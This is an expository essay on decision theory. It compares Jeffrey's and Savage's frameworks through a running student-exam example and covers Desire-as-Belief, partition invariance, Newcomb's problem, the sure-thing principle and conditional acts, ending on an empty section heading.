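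Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a fully specific possibility includes the truth about what is good. He says it would be good if pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer forever. His actual opinion that pain is bad makes him think this case very improbable, but doesn't change the value he assigns to it. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a possibility this specific would also have to settle whether it is good. An anti-Humean can accept that "it will rain" is good or bad without accepting propositions that evaluate themselves.

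However, Schwarz's point about scales weakens their case. If we keep the values of worlds fixed, des_A(A) = des(A and A) = des(A), so Invariance is true by definition. Lewis's argument therefore still works against an anti-Humean who measures desire on that scale, as someone who thinks goodness is a fixed feature of each world might well.

An anti-Humean who keeps des(T) fixed instead can escape, but only by letting the content of "A is good" change as she learns. After she learns A, the desirability of A equals des(T), so according to the thesis P(G given A) must equal des(T) too, whatever A is. If "A is good" always expressed the same proposition, she would have to be as confident that war is good, given that there is a war, as that peace is good, given that there is peace. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the content has to change. Hájek and Pettit's *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) had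 already proposed this "indexicality loophole", on which the goodness of a proposition depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the order of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed while the numbers assigned to them change, so the view needn't make goodness subjective.

Byrne and Hájek argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997) that an anti-Humean can avoid Lewis's refutation by adopting a version of causal decision theory, or by saying that the refutation applies only to highly idealized agents. Campbell claims in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017) that principles Lewis accepted disprove one of his essential assumptions.

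But even without Invariance, the simple thesis fails because it treats goodness as all or nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, so according to the thesis your desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, so your desire to save both should be close to 2, but no probability is above 1. With six friends in the water, the thesis implies that you could be at most about one-sixth confident that saving any particular one of them would be good.

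Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula once we sort worlds by how good they are. Humeans and anti-Humeans disagree about whether people's desires determine how good a world is, but both can accept the thesis because the formula doesn't depend on the answer.

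### Learning about one's own values

So far the student has learned only about the world, and the utilities of her four worlds have stayed the same. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* extends Jeffrey's framework to agents who are unsure how much they value their options. The agent begins with a coarse option, A, and refines it by distinguishing two ways of carrying it out that she hadn't considered. She doesn't know in advance what values she will give them, so she has a probability distribution over those values.

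This distribution must meet two conditions. First, by a reflection principle, her current value for A must equal the value she expects A to have after refinement, which is the expected value of q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂. The values of the two versions are u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability of the first version given A. She therefore can't expect reflection to make A look better or worse on average. Second, she must think it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

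The paper proves that if refinement is free and A is currently her best option, she should expect to do strictly better by refining before she chooses. The better of two versions is worth more than their average unless the two are worth the same. For example, suppose the student realizes that she could study alone or with a friend. She expects one to be worth 8 and the other 4 but doesn't yet know which, and if she decided to study without thinking further, she would be equally likely to do either. Studying is therefore worth 6 to her now, but after thinking about it she can choose the version worth 8.

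The gain comes from being able to choose. If a friend were going to decide how she studied, finding out which version she preferred would still leave studying worth 6 on average. The theorem is similar to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility if her acts don't affect the states. In practice, refinement takes time, so the paper adds that if each refinement lowers utility by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least that amount.

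Refinement can also resolve conflicts between values. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is both kinder and more honest than any alternative. They then don't have to decide how much each value matters.

The same can happen between people. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and any division seems to benefit one at the expense of the other. Then they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The paper proves that in certain two-person games of pure conflict, the best equilibrium has a higher expected total payoff after one player refines an option. This doesn't hold for games such as chess, whose rules guarantee that one player's gain is the other's loss. The theorem requires only that the players don't expect the changes in their payoffs to be exactly opposed, but the proof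 uses the stronger assumption that these changes don't tend to go in opposite directions.

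## Why the result does not depend on how the possibilities are divided

When the student realized that she could study alone or with a friend, the value of studying stayed at 6 as long as someone else would decide which. In Jeffrey's theory, dividing an option into cases never changes its value, whether we sort the cases by exam result, by where she studies or by tomorrow's weather. Philosophers call this property partition invariance. Savage's state-by-state formula lacks it, and so do some versions of causal decision theory.

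### The proof

Changing the partition changes both the weights and the values we average, so it isn't obvious that the total should stay the same. The proof relies on the law of total probability: the probability of something is the average of its probabilities in the different cases, weighted by how likely each case is. If B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ is a partition and w is any world, then

P(w given A) = Σ P(Bᵢ given A) × P(w given A and Bᵢ)

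With this partition, Jeffrey's formula values A at

Σ P(Bᵢ given A) × des(A and Bᵢ)

1. The desirability of "A and Bᵢ" is itself an average over worlds, so we can write the sum as
Σᵢ P(Bᵢ given A) × [Σ_w P(w given A and Bᵢ) × u(w)]

2. Now collect the terms that belong to each world:
Σ_w [Σᵢ P(Bᵢ given A) × P(w given A and Bᵢ)] × u(w)

3. By the law of total probability, the expression in brackets is P(w given A), which leaves
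Σ_w P(w given A) × u(w)

The Bs no longer appear, so any other partition would have led to the same sum.

We can also prove this without using single worlds, which helps when every proposition splits into smaller ones and no single world has positive probability. We take a second partition, C₁, C₂, …, Cₘ, and use Jeffrey's formula to split each "A and Bᵢ" by the Cs. This gives a sum over all combinations "Bᵢ and Cⱼ". If we start with the Cs and split by the Bs, we get the same sum, so both partitions give the same value for A. Joyce extends this property to infinite partitions whose members can be listed one after another.

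### Library or television

Suppose that when the student studies, she goes to the library five times out of six and otherwise sits in front of the television. She passes with probability 0.9 if she studies in the library and 0.3 if she studies in front of the television. Studying in the library is therefore worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and studying in front of the television is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1. The average is

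des(study) = 5/6 × 7 + 1/6 × 1 = 6

as before. Her overall chance of passing if she studies also comes out as before, at 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.8. (If she can simply decide to go to the library, that is an option in its own right, worth 7.)

The weights have to be her own probabilities. If she gave the two places equal weight because there are two of them, studying would be worth 4. If she then noticed that the town has two libraries and gave each of the three places equal weight, studying would be worth 5, although her situation would not have changed.

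Even an odd partition gives the same expected utilities. We can divide the possibilities by whether her result "matches" her effort, meaning that she either studies and passes or doesn't study and fails. If she studies, a match has probability 0.8 and is worth 8, and a mismatch has probability 0.2 and is worth −2, so the expected utility is 6. If she doesn't study, a match has probability 0.7 and is worth 0, and a mismatch has probability 0.3 and is worth 10, so the expected utility is 3.

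### Where the state-by-state formula fails

With "pass" and "fail" as columns, the state-by-state formula gave 3.5 for studying and 5.5 for not studying, because it used the same probability of passing for both acts. It gives the right answer if the columns describe how her result depends on whether she studies. Suppose she assigns probability 0.3 to passing either way, 0.5 to passing only if she studies, and 0.2 to failing either way. Suppose she also thinks that whether she studies is no evidence about which of these is true.

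| | passes either way (0.3) | passes only if she studies (0.5) | fails either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| study | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| not study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Studying is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

Studying might also hurt her by making her too tired to pass an exam she would otherwise have passed. If she gives this a probability of 0.1, the other three probabilities must change to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 to keep her chances of passing at 0.8 and 0.3. The totals are still 6 and 3. To use columns like these, she has to decide how likely studying is to hurt her, although the answer doesn't affect the result.

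Here is what the state-by-state formula gives for several sets of columns. Jeffrey's formula gives 6 and 3 for all of them.

| Columns | study | not study |
|---|---|---|
| a single column, "whatever happens" | 6 | 3 |
| pass, fail | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| match, mismatch | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| passes either way, only if she studies, fails either way | 6 | 3 |

Adding detail can make the state-by-state formula less accurate. A single column gives the right answer because the entry for studying is the desirability of studying, already calculated with Jeffrey's formula. Splitting that column into "pass" and "fail" reverses the ranking.

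The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an extreme case from David Lewis's "Causal Decision Theory" (1981), in which each column contains all the worlds of one particular utility. Every act that is possible in a column then has the same value there, so all acts get the same total. In the student's case that total would be 4.5, the average over all worlds. She could use it to judge how well things were likely to go, but not to choose what to do.

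### Why some causal theories need a special partition

Lewis knew that the state-by-state formula depends on the partition, and he used it anyway. Causal decision theorists want to ignore an act's value as evidence for things it doesn't affect, and a single probability for each column does that. But it also ignores the act's influence on the columns, as the student's "pass" and "fail" show. Lewis therefore needed columns that the act can't influence, so that all its effects appear inside the cells. His formula is

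U(A) = Σ P(K) × des(A and K)

where each K is a dependency hypothesis: a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend on what she does now. The entries in the cells are Jeffrey's desirabilities. Skyrms uses the same formula but lets each K describe all the relevant factors that the agent can't influence.

Newcomb's problem shows how much the choice of columns matters. You can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Suppose he is right 90% of the time, whatever people choose, and utility is proportional to money. If the columns are his two possible predictions, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so the formula recommends taking both.

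Now let the columns be "he predicted correctly" and "he predicted wrongly". Taking one box gets 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and taking both gets 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000, so the same formula now recommends taking one box. A commenter in *Decision theory and partition dependence*, a LessWrong forum thread, explains that a causal theory can't use these columns because your choice affects whether the prediction is correct, even though it can't affect the prediction itself.

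Hitchcock's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation* explains that causal decision theories and theories that define causation in terms of probability both remove spurious correlations by conditioning on the members of a carefully chosen partition. We can only expect this to work with the right partition.

### Causal formulas without a special partition

Causal decision theory can avoid this restriction with two changes. One is to replace P(S) with the probability that S would be true if you did A. If you took one box, the prediction would be correct only if the predictor had expected one box, so "correct" gets weight p, your probability that he expected one box. Taking one box is then worth p × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which is $1,000 more, so the columns "correct" and "wrong" now give the causal answer of taking both boxes.

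However, new weights are not enough if the cells still contain Jeffrey's desirabilities. If the table has a single column, "whatever happens", that column has weight 1 for both acts. The cells are then the desirabilities of the acts themselves, 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, so the formula again recommends taking one box.

The entries therefore have to change too. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the problem with an example from the philosopher Paul Weirich. Someone who is offered a bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri wants to know what would happen if he bet, given that the capital is St. Louis. He supposes the bet as something he might bring about, but supposes that the capital is St. Louis as something he might learn. He can't do both by supposing the single proposition "I bet and the capital is St. Louis". Weirich and Howard Sobel replace the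 value of "A and S" with the value of A given S. Sobel starts from a formula that sums over single worlds and proves that, with this replacement, any partition gives the same result. Joyce also has an invariant version, which is part of a general formula covering both evidential and causal theories.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Joyce argues that a theory of choice needs partition invariance because nobody describes a decision completely. "Study and pass" leaves open what grade the student gets, how tired she is and whether she misses a friend's party, and she may care about all of these. Joyce calls decisions described this incompletely "small-world" decisions. In a "grand-world" decision, the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. According to Joyce, Savage's formula is guaranteed to be correct only for grand-world decisions, but people actually face small-world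 ones.

The terms "small world" and "large world" come from Savage, who used them differently. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains his distinction with two proverbs he used. In a small world you can always "look before you leap", whereas in a large world you must sometimes "cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage held that his theory was valid only in small worlds. This makes Joyce's objection harder to avoid, because the state-by-state formula needs a complete description to be safe, but only a simple description lets us consider every possibility in advance.

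The student faces the same problem each time she adds detail. Suppose she divides passing into a bare pass and a distinction. Studying probably makes a distinction more likely, so a single probability for "distinction" would cause the same mistake as a single probability for "pass". She would again have to look for columns that her studying doesn't affect. With Jeffrey's formula, she can add the detail or leave it out without changing the answer.

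The objection also applies to Lewis, since a dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how everything the student cares about depends on her act, and no student has probabilities for hypotheses like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a logical objection. If different partitions lead to different recommendations, more than one act can have the highest expected utility under an accurate description of the problem, so having the highest expected utility is no longer enough to make an act the solution.

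### Replies from those who accept a special partition

Lewis can easily answer the logical complaint, because his theory specifies which partition to use, and that partition gives one answer. He never claimed that every accurate description would work.

The agent also has some freedom in how finely she divides the possibilities. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow considers partitions in which each member, together with an act, fixes the objective chances of the possible outcomes. He proves that if one such partition divides another more finely, both give the same causal utility, assuming that the agent has no special information about the future and matches her degrees of belief to the chances.

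Suppose that under K, the student's chance of passing is 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't. We can split K according to whether it rained yesterday. Her chances are the same in both parts, so studying has the same value in both, and its total expected utility doesn't change. She can ignore any detail that doesn't affect her chances.

A more serious objection is that dependency hypotheses are too complicated for people to use. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) accepts this and replaces dependency hypotheses with causal hypotheses about a limited set of variables. Each consists of a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the chances. The student might consider only her effort, the difficulty of the exam and her result, as long as she doesn't leave out a common cause of any two of them. Such an agent still needs a special partition, but it is simple enough for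 her to use.

The paper also argues that the special partition is useful. Put in terms of the student, its example has two hypotheses about the chances, which she thinks equally likely. Under the first, the chance that she studies is 0.2 and the chance that the exam is easy is 0.4. Under the second, the chances are 0.8 and 0.6. Studying and the exam being easy are independent under each hypothesis. When she averages the hypotheses, her probability of an easy exam is 0.5, but it is 0.56 given that she studies, because studying is evidence for the hypothesis that makes an easy exam more likely. If she conditioned on her act, this correlation would count in favor of studying, even if she were certain that studying doesn't affect whether the exam is easy. Lewis's method avoids this by calculating the value of studying under each hypothesis and then averaging with probabilities that don't depend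 on her act.

Critics of invariance can also say that the invariant causal formulas still rely on the special partition implicitly. A commenter on LessWrong argues this for probabilities of the form "S would be true if I did A". We can calculate these probabilities if we know which facts the act can't affect, and we can recover those facts from the probabilities, since they are the ones whose probability is the same whatever we suppose about the act. The commenter calls the difference between the formulas "cosmetic", but hasn't proved that the two procedures always undo each other. The difference does seem cosmetic with respect to the information the agent needs, because she can't apply any causal theory without opinions about what her act affects. An invariant formula only lets her write down the rest of the problem however she likes.

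*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* discusses two conditions for suitable columns, proposed by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The agent must be certain what good and bad things would come with each act in a given state, and certain that her act makes no difference to which state is actual. The columns "passes either way", "passes only if she studies" and "fails either way" meet both conditions if she cares only about effort and result. "Pass" and "fail" don't, because she thinks studying might affect whether she passes. But if she also cares about her grade, the three columns don't settle everything that matters to her, so the small-world problem returns under Gibbard's conditions.

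### How far invariance supports Jeffrey's rule

Partition invariance is a strong reason not to apply the state-by-state formula to whatever table we draw up, but a much weaker reason to choose the option with the highest desirability. Other rules are also partition invariant, including some bad ones. Suppose we rank each option by its worst possible world. The worst world in which the student studies is the same however we group the worlds, so this rule is partition invariant. Under this rule she should not study, because failing without studying is worth 0 and failing after studying is worth −2. This would be so even if studying made her almost certain to pass.

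Joyce argues that, among theories that average utilities using probabilities, partition invariance leads to an equation of Jeffrey's form. But it doesn't determine which probabilities go into the equation, which is what evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about.

Changing the student's story shows how little we can conclude from invariance. Suppose that studying doesn't help her. Conscientious students pass with probability 0.9 and other students with probability 0.2, whether or not they study. Her probability that she is conscientious is 6/7 given that she studies and 1/7 given that she doesn't, or 1/2 overall. Her probability of passing is still 0.8 given that she studies and 0.3 given that she doesn't, so the four worlds have the same probabilities as before.

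| | conscientious | not conscientious |
|---|---|---|
| study | 7 | 0 |
| not study | 9 | 2 |

Jeffrey's formula gives 6/7 × 7 + 1/7 × 0 = 6 for studying and 1/7 × 9 + 6/7 × 2 = 3 for not studying. Lewis's formula uses 1/2 for both columns and gives 3.5 and 5.5. We also got 3.5 and 5.5 from the columns "pass" and "fail". They were wrong there because studying improved her chances, and a causal decision theorist will say they are right here because studying doesn't.

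Jeffrey's formula gives 6 and 3 in both stories, whichever partition we use. Both times, it correctly measures how welcome the news that she studies would be. An evidential decision theorist has to argue that she should study even in the second story, and that argument can't rest on partition invariance.

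## Savage's acts as functions and Jeffrey's single set of propositions

In the story where conscientious students study more, studying is evidence about the student's character. Savage's theory can't represent this because it gives the student no probabilities for her own acts. She has beliefs about events, desires about consequences, and a choice among acts. Jeffrey uses one set of propositions for all three.

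### States, outcomes and acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, a state of the world specifies everything relevant that the agent is unsure of and can't control, and an event is a set of states. An outcome is something good or bad that finally happens to her. She has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a very comfortable stroll to dry weather and a miserable wet one to rain. Two plans with the same outcome in every state are therefore the same act.

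Savage requires the agent to have preferences over every such function, including those that nobody could perform. Broome calls this the Rectangular Field Assumption. The student's example has three states (she passes either way, passes only if she studies, or fails either way) and the four outcomes from her first table, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 functions. Only two of them, studying and not studying, are open to her. Six others have her study in some states and not in others. The best of these is to study only in the state where it makes a difference, but she would need to know which state she was in to do that. Each of the remaining 56 assigns at least one state an outcome which that state rules out, such as passing in the state where she fails either way.

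A constant act assigns the same outcome to every state, such as a miserable wet stroll in both rain and sunshine. Savage's agent ranks only acts, so Savage uses constant acts to rank outcomes. The agent prefers one outcome to another if she prefers the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second. All four of the student's constant acts are impossible. For instance, no act could make her study and pass in the state where she fails whether or not she studies.

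### How Savage gets probabilities from preferences

With so many acts in the ranking, Savage can work out an agent's beliefs from her preferences. Suppose we offer her a prize if it rains tomorrow or the same prize if it snows. If she prefers to bet on rain, and the prize is equally good in either weather, she must think rain more likely. Savage makes this the definition of thinking one event more likely than another. These are his axioms in plain words:

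| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1, ordering | She can compare any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. |
| P2, sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states. |
| P3, state neutrality | She ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event she supposes to be true, unless she is certain that the event is false. |
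| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. |
| P5 | She is not indifferent between all acts. |
| P6, non-atomicity | If she prefers g to f, she can divide the states into finitely many events so improbable that changing either act's outcome on any one of them, to any outcome at all, leaves her preference as it was. |

P3 and P4 stop the value of the prize from distorting the comparison. If the prize were an ice cream, someone might bet on hot weather because ice cream is better in the heat, even though she expected a cold day.

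The first five axioms yield a ranking of events by probability, and P6 makes the ranking fine enough to give each event a numerical probability. Suppose the agent thinks a coin is fair and regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses as equally probable. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain, her probability of rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses narrow the range, and only one number fits all the comparisons. Savage can then use gambles to measure her utilities, as with the holidays in Cardiff and Bangkok.

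Her preferences therefore determine a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. This is the main attraction of Savage's theory, since preferences among Jeffrey's propositions don't generally determine a single probability function. Chai, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Reconciling Savage's and Luce's modeling of uncertainty*, also value the theory's clean separation of chance from human will, in which nature determines the state, the decision-maker chooses the act, and neither influences the other.

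It is less clear that Savage has defined belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites an objection by Eriksson and Hájek about people who are indifferent between all outcomes. Such a person may be sure that rain is more likely than snow, but she never prefers one bet to another. P5 excludes her from the theorem, so Savage can still use preferences to measure other people's beliefs, but his definition doesn't cover hers.

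### Lemonade on a cold day

State neutrality causes trouble when the value of an outcome depends on the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of choosing between buying lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is better if the weather is hot, so its place in the ranking depends on the state, which P3 forbids. The usual remedy is to include the weather in the outcome, as in "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". But the agent must rank every function, so she must now rank an act that assigns this outcome to the state where the weekend is cold.

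Adding detail to an outcome makes P3 more plausible, but it also increases the number of states that the outcome contradicts. The Rectangular Field Assumption is reasonable only if outcomes contain so little detail that any of them could occur in any state.

Some philosophers, such as James Dreier, think this matters less than it seems. One could regard the contradictory acts as a mathematical convenience. But Savage derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences, and it is hard to see what we could learn about her beliefs from a preference between two contradictions.

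Joyce considers a better defense of strong axioms in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. Real people don't have complete rankings, but we can read the axiom of completeness as requiring only that they could coherently extend their preferences to a complete ranking. He denies that this defense works for constant acts. An agent can extend her preferences to options she hasn't thought about yet, but she may reasonably regard a constant act as impossible.

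### The sure-thing principle

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Republicans would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. The axiom itself compares four acts:

| | E | not E |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

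Since f and g have the same outcome if E is false, a preference between them must depend on X and Y. Replacing Z with W doesn't affect X and Y, so anyone who prefers g to f should also prefer g′ to f′. Savage's formula agrees, because the terms for Z cancel:

U(g) − U(f) = P(E) × [u(Y) − u(X)]

They cancel only if E has the same probability whichever act she chooses. Suppose the student has to choose between two tutors. Her chance of passing is 0.8 with the strict tutor and 0.7 with the easygoing one. If she fails, the easygoing tutor gives her money back, so failing is worth 2 to her with him and 0 with the strict tutor. Passing is worth 4 with either. Jeffrey's formula gives

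strict: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

easygoing: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4

She prefers the easygoing tutor. Then her aunt promises her a present if she passes, which raises the value of passing to 10:

strict: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0

easygoing: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

She now prefers the strict tutor. If E is "she fails", the sure-thing principle forbids this change, because the promise changes only what happens if she passes, and passing is worth the same with both tutors. But the change is sensible, because the strict tutor adds 0.1 to her chance of passing. That increase is worth 0.4 before the promise and 1 after it, while the refund is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 in both cases. Jeffrey's theory allows the change and doesn't have the sure-thing principle as an axiom.

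Savage would reply that "she fails" isn't a suitable event, because her choice of tutor affects it. Suppose that anyone who would pass with the easygoing tutor would also pass with the strict one. The columns can then describe how her result depends on the tutor:

| | passes with either (0.7) | passes only with the strict tutor (0.1) | fails with both (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 4 | 4 | 0 |
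| easygoing | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The totals are again 3.2 and 3.4. The aunt's promise now raises the strict tutor's entry in the middle column from 4 to 10 and leaves the easygoing tutor's entry at 2. The two acts differ in a column that the promise affects, so the principle doesn't apply and she is free to change her mind.

### Why independence is an input

The sure-thing principle is therefore reasonable only for states that the agent considers independent of her acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this undermines Savage's attempt to derive an agent's beliefs from her preferences. Before he can treat his axioms as requirements on her preferences, he must already know which states she believes are independent of her acts.

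Such states can also be hard to find. A smoker deciding whether to quit would naturally consider how long she might live, but smoking affects that. Savage would have her consider instead how her body is disposed to react to smoking. Chai and colleagues give further examples, such as whether your new company will survive its first year.

Savage himself asked whether it is good, or even possible, to insist that "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being" (quoted in Spohn 1977, *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*). The tutor example illustrates the worry that acts influence events, and the lemonade example the worry that events influence well-being.

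The circularity is less damaging if we don't expect preferences to reveal all of an agent's beliefs. Gibbard's version of Savage's theorem explicitly requires the agent to be certain that her acts don't affect the state. Joyce approves, because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. The condition also doesn't require numerical probabilities. The student only has to judge that studying doesn't affect which column she is in, and Savage's theorem can then supply the probabilities of the columns.

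Independence doesn't answer every objection to the principle, however. In a problem due to the French economist Maurice Allais, a lottery draws one of 100 tickets:

| | ticket 1 | tickets 2–34 | tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄. The choice of lottery doesn't affect the draw. The first two columns are the same in both choices, and within each choice the two lotteries agree in the last column, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Some people defend them by saying that winning nothing is worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain. If so, the $0 in L₁ is a different outcome from the $0 in L₃, and the violation disappears. But as with the lemonade, describing outcomes in more detail saves the axiom but adds impossible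 acts. The agent must now also rank acts that yield "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" in situations where nobody offered her anything certain.

### What Jeffrey drops and what it costs

Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank such acts, because she ranks only the possible propositions in a Boolean algebra. "I drink lemonade in hot weather, and the weekend is cold" is the impossible proposition, so she doesn't rank it. The student's four worlds generate fifteen possible propositions, and she can make sense of all of them. She can also use "pass" and "fail" without redescribing them.

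Jeffrey's agent, however, has to think about her own acts the way she thinks about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is as if she assesses her options from a third-person perspective, and suggests that this may be a weakness if a decision model should represent her own point of view.

Spohn holds that an adequate model of decision must not assign probabilities to the acts under consideration, so he considers it a fatal weakness that Jeffrey's does. One of his two arguments is that these probabilities play no role in the decision. A student deciding whether to study needs to know how likely she is to pass if she studies and if she doesn't, but how likely she is to study makes no difference to which option is better.

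The other argument is that we can't use a bet to measure how likely the student thinks she is to study. We can usually measure someone's confidence by the odds at which she will accept a bet. But if we offer the student a bet that she will study, she can decide to study and collect the winnings. She will accept if the winnings are large enough to make studying her best option, and refuse if they are not.

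It follows that she can't have a probability for passing either. If passing is more likely given one act than given the other, we can recover the probability of the act:

P(study) = [P(pass) − P(pass given not study)] / [P(pass given study) − P(pass given not study)]

With her figures, this is (0.55 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5. On Spohn's view, then, the student can assign a probability to passing if she studies, but until she decides, she cannot assign an unconditional probability to passing.

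People do seem to have opinions about how likely they are to do something, but Spohn tries to reinterpret these as opinions about the situations they will face. When he says that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that he is unlikely to face a situation in which wearing them would be best, such as a heat wave or an offer of 1,000 marks. This may be true of shorts, but it is less convincing for a student who knows that she procrastinates, since she can be certain that studying on Friday would be best and still doubt that she will do it.

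Spohn prefers a model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, which has a separate probability function over outcomes for each act and no probabilities for the acts themselves. It gives studying and not studying the same values as Jeffrey's formula does. But it can't give a value to passing, or to "she studies or she doesn't", because those values depend on how likely she is to study. Spohn also concedes that deriving a whole family of probability functions from preferences alone seems hopeless, and much harder than deriving a single one.

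Spohn's first argument doesn't show that Jeffrey's theory gives bad advice, because P(study) cancels out of the comparison between the two acts unless it is 0 or 1. Spohn concludes that this probability is superfluous. Jeffrey can reply that it does no harm in the comparison and that he needs it to value everything else.

### Can a proposition stand in for a Savage act?

If Jeffrey's set of propositions contained Savage's acts, we could treat the two theories as one. Jeffrey once suggested representing an act that yields O₁ in state S₁ and O₂ in state S₂ as the proposition

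(if S₁, then O₁) and (if S₂, then O₂)

Each "if" here is a material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So it is true whenever its first part is false.

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce argues that this can't be correct. Suppose S₁ is the actual state. The second conditional is then true whatever O₂ is, so the agent can make the whole proposition true just by bringing about O₁. But in the same way she can make "(if S₁, then O₁) and (if S₂, then O₃)" true for any O₃. For example, if it is raining and she gets wet walking in it, she has made it true that she gets wet if it rains and wins a million dollars if it is dry.

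Schwarz, in *Overlapping acts*, replies that this is a problem only if every proposition the agent can make true counts as an available act. We have good reason to reject that assumption anyway, because it would make the proposition about the million dollars look like an excellent option. The two conjunctions are different propositions even if S₁ is actual, and we can count one as an act without counting the other.

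Schwarz agrees with Joyce's conclusion, however, and offers two other reasons for it. First, sometimes both conjunctions are available acts, and if S₁ is actual and the agent brings about O₁, she performs both at once, although perhaps only one of them had the highest expected utility. Second, her choice doesn't show which of them she preferred.

His other reason matters more for Jeffrey, because it changes the conditional probabilities. In his example, each cell contains an outcome and its unconditional probability:

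| | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | O₁ (0.1) | O₂ (0.4) |
| A₂ | O₁ (0.4) | O₃ (0.1) |

The probability of O₂ given that the agent performs A₁ is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Suppose we replace A₁ with the proposition "(if S₁, then O₁) and (if S₂, then O₂)". This proposition is also true when she performs A₂ in S₁, since O₁ results there too. Its probability is therefore 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the probability of O₂ given the proposition is 0.4 / 0.9 = 4/9. If O₂ is worth 10 and O₁ is worth 0, the calculated value of the act falls from 8 to about 4.4, because the proposition includes cases in which she performs A₂.

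The overlap arises because both acts lead to O₁ in S₁. We could remove it by including the act in each outcome, as in the student example, where "she studies and passes" can't be true unless she studies. But more detailed outcomes also make more of Savage's functions contradictory.

### Luce and Krantz's conditional acts

Luce and Krantz (1971), in *Conditional expected utility*, changed Savage's functions instead. Spohn explains that they wanted to allow for acts that help determine which events occur. If you travel by plane, for example, you can't have a car crash on the way. Their acts are therefore functions defined on only some of the states. If f is an act defined on the event A, g is an act defined on B, and A and B are incompatible, the act that combines them has the value

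P(A given A or B) × u(f) + P(B given A or B) × u(g)

This is the same averaging as in Jeffrey's desirability axiom.

The psychologist Duncan Luce often used the example of a trip from New York to Boston, which you could make by plane, bus, car or train. Suppose each of these trips could go in ten different ways. A state in Savage's theory has to specify how all four trips would go, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 states, and you need 9,999 probabilities. You have to judge how likely it is that the plane and the car would both have been late, though you will take at most one of them. If you consider each way of traveling separately, there are only 40 possibilities, and 36 probabilities are enough.

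This approach loses the clean separation between chance and choice. By choosing the plane, you make some events true and rule out others, so both you and nature select events. Luce came to dislike treating chance and choice alike. In a book published in 2000, he rejected the more elegant unified model because, he wrote, deciding how to make a trip is very different from the risks that come with the decision. The same objection applies to Jeffrey's algebra, in which "I fly" and "the plane is late" are both propositions.

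Chai and colleagues keep Savage's functions but relax his requirements for events. In an ordinary algebra, if "the plane is late" and "the car is late" are events, "both are late" must be one too. They allow collections of events, called mosaics, that lack some of these combinations, so you need no probability for both being late. They prove that every model of the kind in Luce's 2000 book has an equivalent of this form. But you still need states that your choice doesn't affect, which was the original difficulty with the exam.

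### Bradley's algebra of conditionals

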